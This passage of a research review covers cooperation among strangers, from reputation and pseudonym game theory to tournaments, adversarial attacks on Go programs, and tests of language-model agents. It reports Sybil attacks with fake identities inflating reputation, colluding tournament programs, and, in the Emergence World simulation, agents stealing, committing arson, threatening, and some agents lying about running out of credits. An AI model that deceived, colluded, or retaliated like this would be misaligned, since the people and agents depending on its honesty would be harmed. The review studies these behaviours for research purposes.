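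Cooperation is harder to sustain this way in buying and selling than in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a buyer gains 1 from trusting an honest seller, loses 1 by trusting a cheat and gets 0 by staying away. A buyer who has met one cheat still does best to trust the next seller, who is probably honest, so the punishment never spreads. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, found a way around this for large communities of patient players. In the version that Pei describes, sellers give good service for a long period, then bad service for an agreed period while buyers go on trusting them, then good service forever. A buyer who met a cheat in the first period waits until the second to stop trusting, when the buyer loses nothing by refusing because every seller is giving bad service anyway. All the traders have to follow the same schedule, which is hard to imagine among strangers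 who have never communicated.

### What one bad member can do

In Kandori's scheme, a single mistake would end cooperation for good, just as a deliberate defection does, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky point out in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement* that his model leaves mistakes out. Ellison's amnesties allow cooperation to survive if each player has a small, independent chance of defecting by accident in each round. This result depends on errors being rare relative to the size of the population. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, report a proof by Eric Friedman that cooperation among anonymous players collapses if the population is large enough for at least one error in a typical round.

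A faulty or hostile member that always defects does more damage than occasional accidents, because it restarts the collapse each time the others return to cooperating. Ellison acknowledged that one such "crazy" player would defeat the contagion strategies. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved that no other strategy can sustain anonymous cooperation in large populations either. In the simplest case, each player independently has some fixed chance of being a type that always defects. As the population grows, players in every equilibrium defect almost all the time, however patient they are.

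The proof depends on how hard it is to notice one more defector. If a rational player begins to defect constantly, the others see what they would have seen if the population had contained one more bad type. They cannot punish that player without also reacting to bad types who would have defected anyway. In a very large population with an average of 100 bad types, Sugaya and Wolitzky's formula implies that one extra defector changes the probability of any collective response by at most about 4 percentage points. With an average of one bad type, the limit is about 37 points, so the threat of punishment can still have some effect.

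The theorem applies to anonymous players. Sugaya and Wolitzky note in an earlier working paper that if players can recognise each other, patient ones can give up collective punishment and play a separate two-player game with each partner. A bad type then spoils only its own relationships. But any given pair may hardly ever meet, which was the original difficulty.

### Letting the record follow the player

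Players can avoid this difficulty if they learn how a new partner has treated other people. Kandori also shows that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome when each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically. Members then punish anyone with a bad label, even someone they have never dealt with, and go on cooperating with everyone else.

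Cooperation between strangers is hard to sustain when they can hide their past actions. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies anonymous players who choose whether to disclose signals of what they have done. Players who expect to stay long enough almost never cooperate, while those with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation in certain games. Unlike in a fixed pair, then, a longer future does not always help.

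Changing names is another way to hide a record. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found out and drove her away, she told new stories in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse.

In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point and mutual defection earns nothing, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what any name has done, but not who is using that name.

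If names are permanent, a light punishment is enough. A defector's partner in the next round defects against it, and then everyone forgives. This sustains full cooperation if a player's chance of staying for another round is at least one half, the same threshold as for the fixed pair above.

If players can change names freely, a defector can return under a new one. Other players take it for a newcomer and cooperate, so the defection goes unpunished. The population could respond to any defection by defecting against everyone, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Even temporary collective punishment fails in a large population, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

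The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Suppose that 10% of players leave after each round. A defector gains 1 point and has a 90% chance of playing the next round as a newcomer. It will probably meet an established player and lose 2 points if that player defects. It may instead meet another newcomer, whom it could have exploited for 1 extra point under its old name. Established players have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time for the expected loss to cancel the gain.

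Honest newcomers suffer the same treatment, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. The cost to the population depends on how long players stay:

| Average stay | How often established players defect against newcomers | Average payoff per round (full cooperation = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 rounds | 69% | 0.89 |
| 10 rounds | 58% | 0.95 |
| 100 rounds | 51% | 0.995 |

These figures follow from Friedman and Resnick's formulas for a large population that makes very few mistakes. In each case the average player loses a little over half a point in a lifetime, which matters much more when the lifetime is short.

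Any arrangement has to make established players better off than newcomers, or someone will defect and come back as a newcomer. Transferring value from newcomers to established players creates that difference with the least waste. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other arrangement does significantly better, as long as the population is large, mistakes sometimes happen and fewer than 30% of players leave each round. Letting newcomers start with low-stakes dealings wastes more, because both sides forgo the gains from larger ones.

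Some online markets already had customs like this in 2001. People trading cards for the game Magic expected the trader without a reputation to send their card first and hope the other would send theirs. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately.

An entry fee for each name could replace the mistreatment of newcomers, but people value money differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times more to poor players than to rich ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. A fee that deterred rich players from defecting and returning under a new name would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points. A lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10 points, so poor players would stay out. Friedman and Resnick preferred an intermediary that issues each person a single permanent pseudonym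 per community, without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom.

### One actor with many names

An actor can also use many names at once, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a malicious agent registers four identities and uses three of them to report good dealings with the fourth. The fourth identity then appears to have several satisfied partners when another agent checks its record, and the false praise dilutes any genuine complaint.

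Making newcomers accept bad treatment at first is also a weaker remedy for easily replaced names when one actor can hold several names and choose its partners. Friedman and Resnick's model matches partners at random, so a newcomer nearly always accepts that treatment from a different actor. If an actor can choose its partners, one of its names can mistreat another, and the actor as a whole loses nothing. It can build up respectable names this way and discard one after each fraud. An entry fee holds up better because the actor has to pay it for every name.

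Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. That is nearly 90 agents per person, so the number of agents endorsing something on such a platform is a poor guide to how many people support it. The ratio does not show how many of the agents were there to deceive, because a person can have honest reasons to run many agents.

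### Agents that can be copied, renamed or reset

Reid and colleagues apply the problem of easily changed names to software, because an agent in an open environment can defect and then present itself as a different agent in its next encounter. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but an agent that someone runs on their own machine has no comparable issuer. Friedman and Resnick's assumption that names can be changed freely therefore fits many AI agents at least as well as it fitted the internet users of 2001.

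Their assumption of a complete and truthful public record fits less well. They adopted it to isolate the effect of name changes, and did not examine whether players report each other honestly. Reid and colleagues know of no reputation system in use that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when summarising reports.

According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. But the principal behind an agent may have a great deal to lose. A café chain, for example, remains the same company however often it renames or copies its buying agent. Reid and colleagues therefore propose tying each agent's identity to a verified principal. This would bring back something close to permanent names, but the registries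 it requires are still at an early stage.

Resetting an agent causes a different problem, because every strategy in this section requires players to act on what happened before. Some agents run for a long time and accumulate information, while others exist only for a single task. A single-task agent cannot retaliate for what happened in an earlier encounter unless its principal kept a record and passes it on.

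Ellison's amnesties rely on mistakes being independent, an assumption that copies of one model may also break. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model often make the same choice, so a bad decision by one is likely to be repeated by many. When its agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic expects agents in open environments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

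## Game-playing programs against unfamiliar opponents

Every program provably has some opponent it handles badly, but only experiments can show how a particular program fares when its opponents change. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known early experiment of this kind, a computer tournament described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). He recruited entrants, mainly experts in game theory, who each wrote a program to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Tesfatsion's *Notes on Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma (IPD) Tournaments* (2003), every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The copycat strategy tit-for-tat had the highest total score.

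Tit-for-tat can never outscore the program it is playing. It defects only after the other program has defected, so it suffers at least as many lone defections as it inflicts. It won the tournament by earning good scores with many partners, so its success depended on who they were. If two copies of tit-for-tat enter a small tournament with one program that always defects and one that always cooperates, tit-for-tat wins under Axelrod's rules and the payoffs used earlier. If one more unconditional cooperator enters, the program that always defects wins instead, because it now has two opponents that never retaliate.

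| Program | Total with one unconditional cooperator | Total with two unconditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (each copy) | 1,999 | 2,599 |
| Always defects | 1,608 | 2,608 |
| Always cooperates (each copy) | 1,800 | 2,400 |

Axelrod's second tournament drew 62 entries, whose authors all knew the results of the first. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, notes that many of these programs would have done much better than tit-for-tat against the original entrants. But they played each other, and tit-for-tat won again.

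It is less clear how well tit-for-tat does against other fields of entrants. The original tournament code is lost, but the submitted programs survive, and *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports running them again. Tit-for-tat won the rerun too, and it was hard to beat as long as most of the field consisted of the original entries, which were especially favourable to it. The same project also ran a tournament with every available strategy, the largest ever held. According to *A new preprint* (2025), a post announcing the work, tit-for-tat did not win, and the best program from Axelrod's second tournament came 16th. Almost all of the top fifteen were produced by machine learning. These newer programs may not do well everywhere either, since *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared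 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings.

### Strategies that the early tournaments did not anticipate

In 2004, a team from the University of Southampton entered about 60 programs in an anniversary competition. The programs recognised each other by a coded sequence of opening moves. One of the pair then cooperated for the rest of the match while the other defected and collected 5 points per round. The programs that gave up points in these matches defected against outsiders. Southampton's entries took the top three places, and many of its other programs finished near the bottom.

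Two Southampton programs earned 5 points per round between them, when mutual cooperation would have earned them 6. This lowered the team's total, and the team came out ahead only because the competition ranked programs individually. The tactic is related to the Sybil attack. A program that did well against 60 independent strangers might do badly against 60 that share an owner.

The other surprise came from mathematics. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other does. The player needs to remember only the previous round. In one of their examples, she cooperates with these probabilities:

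- 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round
- 1/2 if she cooperated and her opponent defected
- 7/26 if she defected and her opponent cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Over a long game, her average score X and her opponent's average score Y then satisfy

X − 1 = 3 × (Y − 1)

Mutual defection gives each player 1 point per round, and her gain above that level is three times her opponent's. If he always defects, both average 1 point. If he always cooperates, she still defects in 4 rounds out of 11, and she averages about 3.73 points to his 1.91. He can't average more than that, so an opponent who cares only about his own score does best by always cooperating.

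The proof starts from the long-run frequencies of the four possible outcomes of a round. Press and Dyson write any weighted sum of the two scores as a determinant, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. One column of the grid depends only on the first player's probabilities, and another contains the weighted payoffs. A determinant is zero whenever two of its columns are proportional, so the first player can make the weighted sum zero by choosing probabilities that make these two columns proportional. The opponent cannot change this result, even by remembering more rounds. Tit-for-tat is the special case of these strategies in which both players gain equally.

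How well extortion works depends on the opponent. In Press and Dyson's simulations, opponents that made small changes to raise their own scores always drifted towards full cooperation. An opponent that recognises the extortion can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides, in the hope that the extortioner will relent. But refusal achieves nothing if the extortioner is a fixed program that nobody is watching. Two extortioners that each demand three times the other's gain score only 1 point per round, because both demands can be met only if neither gains anything above that.

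Later work supports this. Some strategies of this family did very well in a tournament modelled on Axelrod's, but *The Art of War* notes that they are generally unstable in evolving populations unless they can identify their opponents. People sometimes give in to these strategies. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, extortion earned more than a generous strategy when the game was long and the participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate players averaged more than they would have through mutual cooperation.

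### Agents with incompatible conventions

Researchers later repeated Axelrod's experiment with agents that learn their own strategies by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to higher scores. Such an agent adapts to the opponents it meets in training, so researchers test it against new ones. Most of the agents below date from 2019 to 2024, and each learned a single game, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The experiments are still useful because they distinguish two ways an agent can fail. It may fail with a partner who is willing to cooperate, because the two have learned incompatible conventions. It may also have a weakness that ordinary opponents never find but a hostile one does.

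The problem with conventions is clear in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA on the version without messages, entirely through self-play. In a two-player variant, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck.

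In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, an earlier program trained on human games, served as the human-like player. They also trained an agent that started with networks trained on human games and then improved through self-play. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%.

| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's average score |
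|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Neither DORA nor SearchBot was simply the stronger player, because a lone SearchBot did not do well among six DORAs and a lone DORA did not score above average among six SearchBots. The two training runs are even better evidence that agents can do badly because their opponents are unfamiliar. The runs used the same method and differed only in their random starting point, yet each run's agent did badly among copies of the other.

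Bakhtin and colleagues think that the runs settled on different equilibria. In Diplomacy, one player can support another's attack, but the support order works only if it exactly matches the attack. Two players who would both gain from an alliance can therefore fail to coordinate because each expects a different move from the other. The agent that began with human games seems to have kept conventions that suited human-like partners, but these did not help it among DORAs.

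The experiment probably makes it harder for an unfamiliar agent to join a group than it would usually be. The other six agents are copies of one program, so they follow the same conventions and coordinate perfectly without the newcomer. Seven programs from seven developers would be closer to an open setting.

### Cooking with people

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why wrongly expecting perfect play does more damage when players share a goal. In a zero-sum game, an agent that expects perfect play benefits from its opponent's mistakes. In one example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In the matching example with a shared score, the agent picks a branch worth 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1.

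Carroll and colleagues compared three agents in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it in a dish for 20 points. One agent had learned by self-play, one had trained with a population of other learning agents, and one had trained with a model of a human player. The researchers built the human model by training it to imitate recordings of people playing together, using about 16 games for each of five kitchens.

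The researchers then recruited 60 people online, and each played in all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more overall than either of the others. It did better than both in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two.

The failures were often simple. In one kitchen, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it would wait for its partner to deliver the soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents that had not trained with the human model usually expected traffic to go in one direction, and they kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

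Training with the human model helped agents less with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which the simulated partner could not do. Tests with partners that cannot adapt can therefore exaggerate how badly an agent will do with people. The researchers also considered whether the human model had helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations, but they thought this unlikely because training with a population should have had the same benefit and did not.

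More varied training helps little if it leaves out what real partners want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who wants to cook only with tomatoes in a kitchen that also offers onions. An agent trained by an existing method for working with unfamiliar partners ignored this preference and made mixed soups that were worth nothing. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) had more success by training an agent to handle several distinct conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, 25 people played with four agents, and only this one beat the average that people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was barely significant (p = 0.045) and comes from a single kitchen.

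In newer work, the agent learns about its partner during the game. *CooT* (2025) takes this approach in *Overcooked*. In its human study, each participant plays with seven different agents in each of three kitchens, so the people also have to keep adjusting to strangers, whereas each of Carroll and colleagues' participants played with one agent throughout.

### Partners kept out of training

The *Overcooked* and Diplomacy experiments each changed the partners in one game. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a general test. Researchers can train their agents on Melting Pot's 21 games however they like. The agents then face about 85 test scenarios with partners they did not meet in training, with no further learning allowed before the test.

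The held-out partners are trained programs too, and the designers gave them special rewards to produce particular behaviours. In one game, players earn points by picking berries, but the berries stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One partner in this game cleans only if others are cleaning.

Melting Pot also varies who is in the majority. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. When the strangers are in the majority, the scenario often tests whether an agent can pick up their conventions. When the tested agents are in the majority, it usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few outsiders. Another kind of scenario fills the whole game with copies of one agent. Some agents that had done well in a game about chemical reactions proved weak in this scenario because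 they had specialised in part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that maximised its own score and a prosocial version that maximised the group's. In two games, including the stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if others do too, some prosocial agents did about as well in training as the selfish ones. With unfamiliar partners, these prosocial agents' scores fell much closer to those of an agent that moved at random. Defectors exploited them because they had met only cooperators in training and had never learned to protect themselves, a weakness that could not be seen in their training scores.

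Agents trained to be selfish did better on average, but in the river game only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

The same team built the games and the held-out partners, so the designers knew these partners even though the agents did not. Developers can also study a published set of partners and prepare for it. Varying the rules as well can help keep a test unfamiliar. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenSocialJax* with the river game and another game from Melting Pot. They found that language models often discovered the hidden rules but did not reliably sustain cooperation.

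### Opponents trained to find a weakness

An agent that learns Go by self-play always faces an opponent that is trying to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether this training had removed serious weaknesses from KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained attackers that played only against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers had access to its neural network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's weights.

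Training the first attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented this, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

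The second attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

Both attackers were weak at Go and lost to human amateurs. The second one steered the game towards a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo badly misjudged, and then captured the group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture. An agent's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an opponent has found a gap in what the agent learned.

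Go players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Years of games with ordinary strangers can leave such weaknesses undiscovered. DORA had the same problem in two-player Diplomacy. It had beaten top human players, but an opponent that Bakhtin and colleagues trained specifically against it won 90.5% of the time.

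An attacker may not need access to the exact program it targets. Without further training, the second attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but amateurs would normally win almost no games against either. One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run.

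### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the attack. By May 2023, a new version that searched only 32 steps per move won all 50 of its games against the original attacker. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it used a variant of the original method to win 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 steps per move.

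In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The second was nine rounds of training in which a KataGo-based program learned to beat the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the improved program. The third used a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The researchers trained new attackers against each defence once it was in place.

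| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Defender's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from known attacks (December 2023 version) | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, with more such positions (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences had some effect. After the nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers in most games, and new attacks were harder to develop. One attacker that Tseng and colleagues trained separately won 81% of games when the program searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Training that attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program.

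Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped pattern. People find the differences minor and can easily learn to defend against all of them, but the programs had to learn each variation separately. Practice against known attacks can also leave a program vulnerable to a completely different one. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 steps by getting it to give away stones for no reason.

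A robust agent should be relatively easy to build for Go, because each turn allows a limited set of moves and the program already plays far better than any human. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be harder in more open-ended applications. Similar searches have found weaknesses in games that mix cooperation and competition. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) used an automated method to find football situations that a strong game-playing agent handled badly.

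Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power, and suggest that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. Finding those attacks takes much more computing power. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender. They also propose letting the defender keep learning while an attacker studies it, which none of the three defences did.

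## Language-model agents among unfamiliar partners

The agents in the Diplomacy and *Overcooked* experiments could not tell an unfamiliar partner what they were about to do. Agents built on language models can write to each other, though they can still misunderstand each other. They also start a game with general knowledge instead of habits learned from one set of partners. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reinforcement-learning agents did much worse with unseen partners in games where all players share a goal, while language-model agents did as well as before.

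### Two agents, each with half a map

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave each pair of agents a maze that most models could solve alone. The mazes had 36 cells, and the shortest route averaged seven to nine steps. Each agent received a copy with about half the cells hidden, and the two copies together contained the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move but could describe the maze however they liked. After at most 50 turns, another model read the conversation and extracted the agreed route.

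A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and a fraction for getting part of the way. If the shortest route took eight steps and the pair's last valid position was two steps from the goal, it scored (8 − 2)/8, or 0.75.

About half of the 32 models solved nearly every maze when shown the full map. Roughly a third did significantly worse when a single agent had to combine two half-maps. When two copies of a model each had one half-map, almost every model did worse than it had alone. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from working with any partner, familiar or not.

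In one failure, two copies of Grok 3 used different coordinate orders. One listed cells as (row, column) without saying so, and the other used (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) look the same either way, so the mismatch was not obvious. Pairs that took more care to agree on how to describe the maze scored higher, even after Davidson and colleagues controlled for model family and route length.

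The results for mixed pairs depended on who wrote first:

| Writes first | Replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 |

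A pair of different models usually scored between what each model scored with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4 did better on average with each of three other models than with its own copy. The results were very different in Diplomacy, where DORA did badly among agents trained separately by the same method.

When o3 wrote first, it defined a coordinate system, described its half of the maze and asked for the missing cells. When GPT-4.1 mini opened by suggesting a step to the right, o3 adopted that style and planned only a move or two ahead. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over. This substantially improved the result, although o3 had seen only its own half of the map. When o3 joined later, it helped less the longer the two weak agents had already been talking. A café chain that cannot choose which model a seller's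 agent runs on can still have its own agent write first and define the terms.

There is some evidence that models work better with others from the same developer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini did about equally well with copies of themselves (0.36 and 0.39). Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing first, scored higher with Flash-Lite (0.71) than with GPT-4.1 mini (0.58), while GPT-4.1 scored higher with GPT-4.1 mini (0.50) than with Flash-Lite (0.35). *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found no visible same-developer effect in three mixed pairs that included newer models, but only one of those pairs came from a single developer, which is too few to detect an effect.

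Partners that are different models can also catch each other's mistakes. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of the same model than in mixed pairs, and some disagreements were useful. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash misread its own map, and Grok 3 mini pointed out the error so the pair could continue. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that knowing the partner is a copy helps in games where both must make the same choice, but can hurt in games where they must choose differently, because both tend to reason to the same answer.

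### Partners with their own interests

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which agents could gain at each other's expense, unlike the agents in the maze. The contest followed Melting Pot in using held-out partners and in placing each agent sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

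The agents took part in a text-based story. They proposed actions in writing, and a language model acting as game master determined what happened. In one setting, workers chose whether to strike. The boss would raise wages if enough of them did, but anyone who kept working earned that day's pay. In the others, merchants haggled over fruit, friends chose a pub, village elders negotiated an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games.

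Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams therefore competed on the code around the model, which handled tasks such as memory and calculation. They could practise on public scenarios, but the evaluation used 14 new ones with partners they had not seen.

Smith and colleagues scored each agent on its own payoff, scaled so that 0 was the lowest possible result in a scenario and 1 the highest. They designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well for itself only by finding arrangements that also benefited others. A few contained uncooperative partners, to penalise agents that trusted everyone. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline program. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following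 a convention.

The top five agents and the baseline then played one another. The agent that had ranked first came last, below the baseline, and the fourth-ranked agent won. Some of this change may be noise, because the original leader's Elo rating had been only 24 points above the eventual winner's, which implies winning about 53% of comparisons. Still, results with the organisers' partners were a poor guide to which of the top agents would do well with one another.

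Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than in the evaluation. Smith and colleagues suspect that the teams had tailored their agents to the practice material. But the evaluation changed both the scenarios and the partners, so the drop in scores does not isolate the effect of the unfamiliar partners.

### A greedy newcomer

Another early experiment placed a stranger in a group that already had its own customs. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake with 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to the original 100 tons. The group can therefore catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but if the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

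In the newcomer test, four agents had three months to develop a way of sharing the resource. A fifth then joined, knowing nothing of their discussions and instructed to maximise its own profit. All five ran on GPT-4o, the best model in the main experiment. The resource lasted the full twelve months in 33.3% of runs, compared with 53.3% without a newcomer. The average agent's total catch fell from 66 units to about 35, and a measure of equality, on which 100 means that everyone takes the same amount, fell from 94.4 to 71.7.

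The group sometimes coped with the newcomer. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the others talked to it. With five runs in each of three scenarios, the drop in survival also amounts to only three runs, from eight successes to five. Because the newcomer was both unfamiliar and greedy, the test cannot separate the two effects.

### Five towns over fifteen days

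In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer experiment for the company Emergence AI, with five simulated towns of ten agents each running for 15 days. In each of four towns, all the agents used the same model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. All five towns had the same ten roles, rules and set of more than 120 tools, along with live weather, news and internet access.

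Agents constantly lost energy and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits, which an agent could earn by presenting its achievements to the others, receive as a gift or steal. At the town hall, agents could pass laws or remove one another with 70% approval. They also had tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings, acts that the tool descriptions labelled illegal.

The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 violations instead of 352, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact counts.

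| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | All dead after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | All dead within seven days |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Crimes rose steeply, then levelled off |

A low crime count did not always mean that a town was doing well. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly broke any rules, but they died because they neglected to do what they needed to survive. The Claude agents were peaceful but not always honest. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 messages in the Claude town in which an agent falsely pleaded that it had run out of credits, more than in any other town. They counted each message separately, so one lie sent to five neighbours counts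 as five.

The paper suggests that crime in the mixed town may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint. The company's web page attributes it more simply to the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations in the paper's breakdown, and Mira eventually cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

### The same model in different company

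Akkil and colleagues also compared how often each model broke the rules in the two kinds of town:

| Model | Violations per 100 actions, single-model town | Violations per 100 actions, mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |

Normative drift is a change in an agent's behaviour caused partly by the norms of the population around it. If agents do drift in this way, a developer who tests a model only among its own copies may overestimate or underestimate how well it will behave elsewhere.

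The evidence that Claude agents got worse comes from a single episode involving Kade, a risk researcher and one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town. On day 10, after Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were the only violations by a Claude agent in the mixed town. Kade took fewer actions in the Claude town, where the same rate would have produced only about 1.3 violations, so its clean record there could easily be luck. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the clean records of all ten Claude agents there.

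Emergence AI says on its web page that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation against one arsonist than like adopting a local norm. The absence of confirmed lies by Claude agents is also evidence against the claim, since Akkil and colleagues confirmed 12 lies in the mixed town. However, the town had only two Claude agents, so this may be chance.

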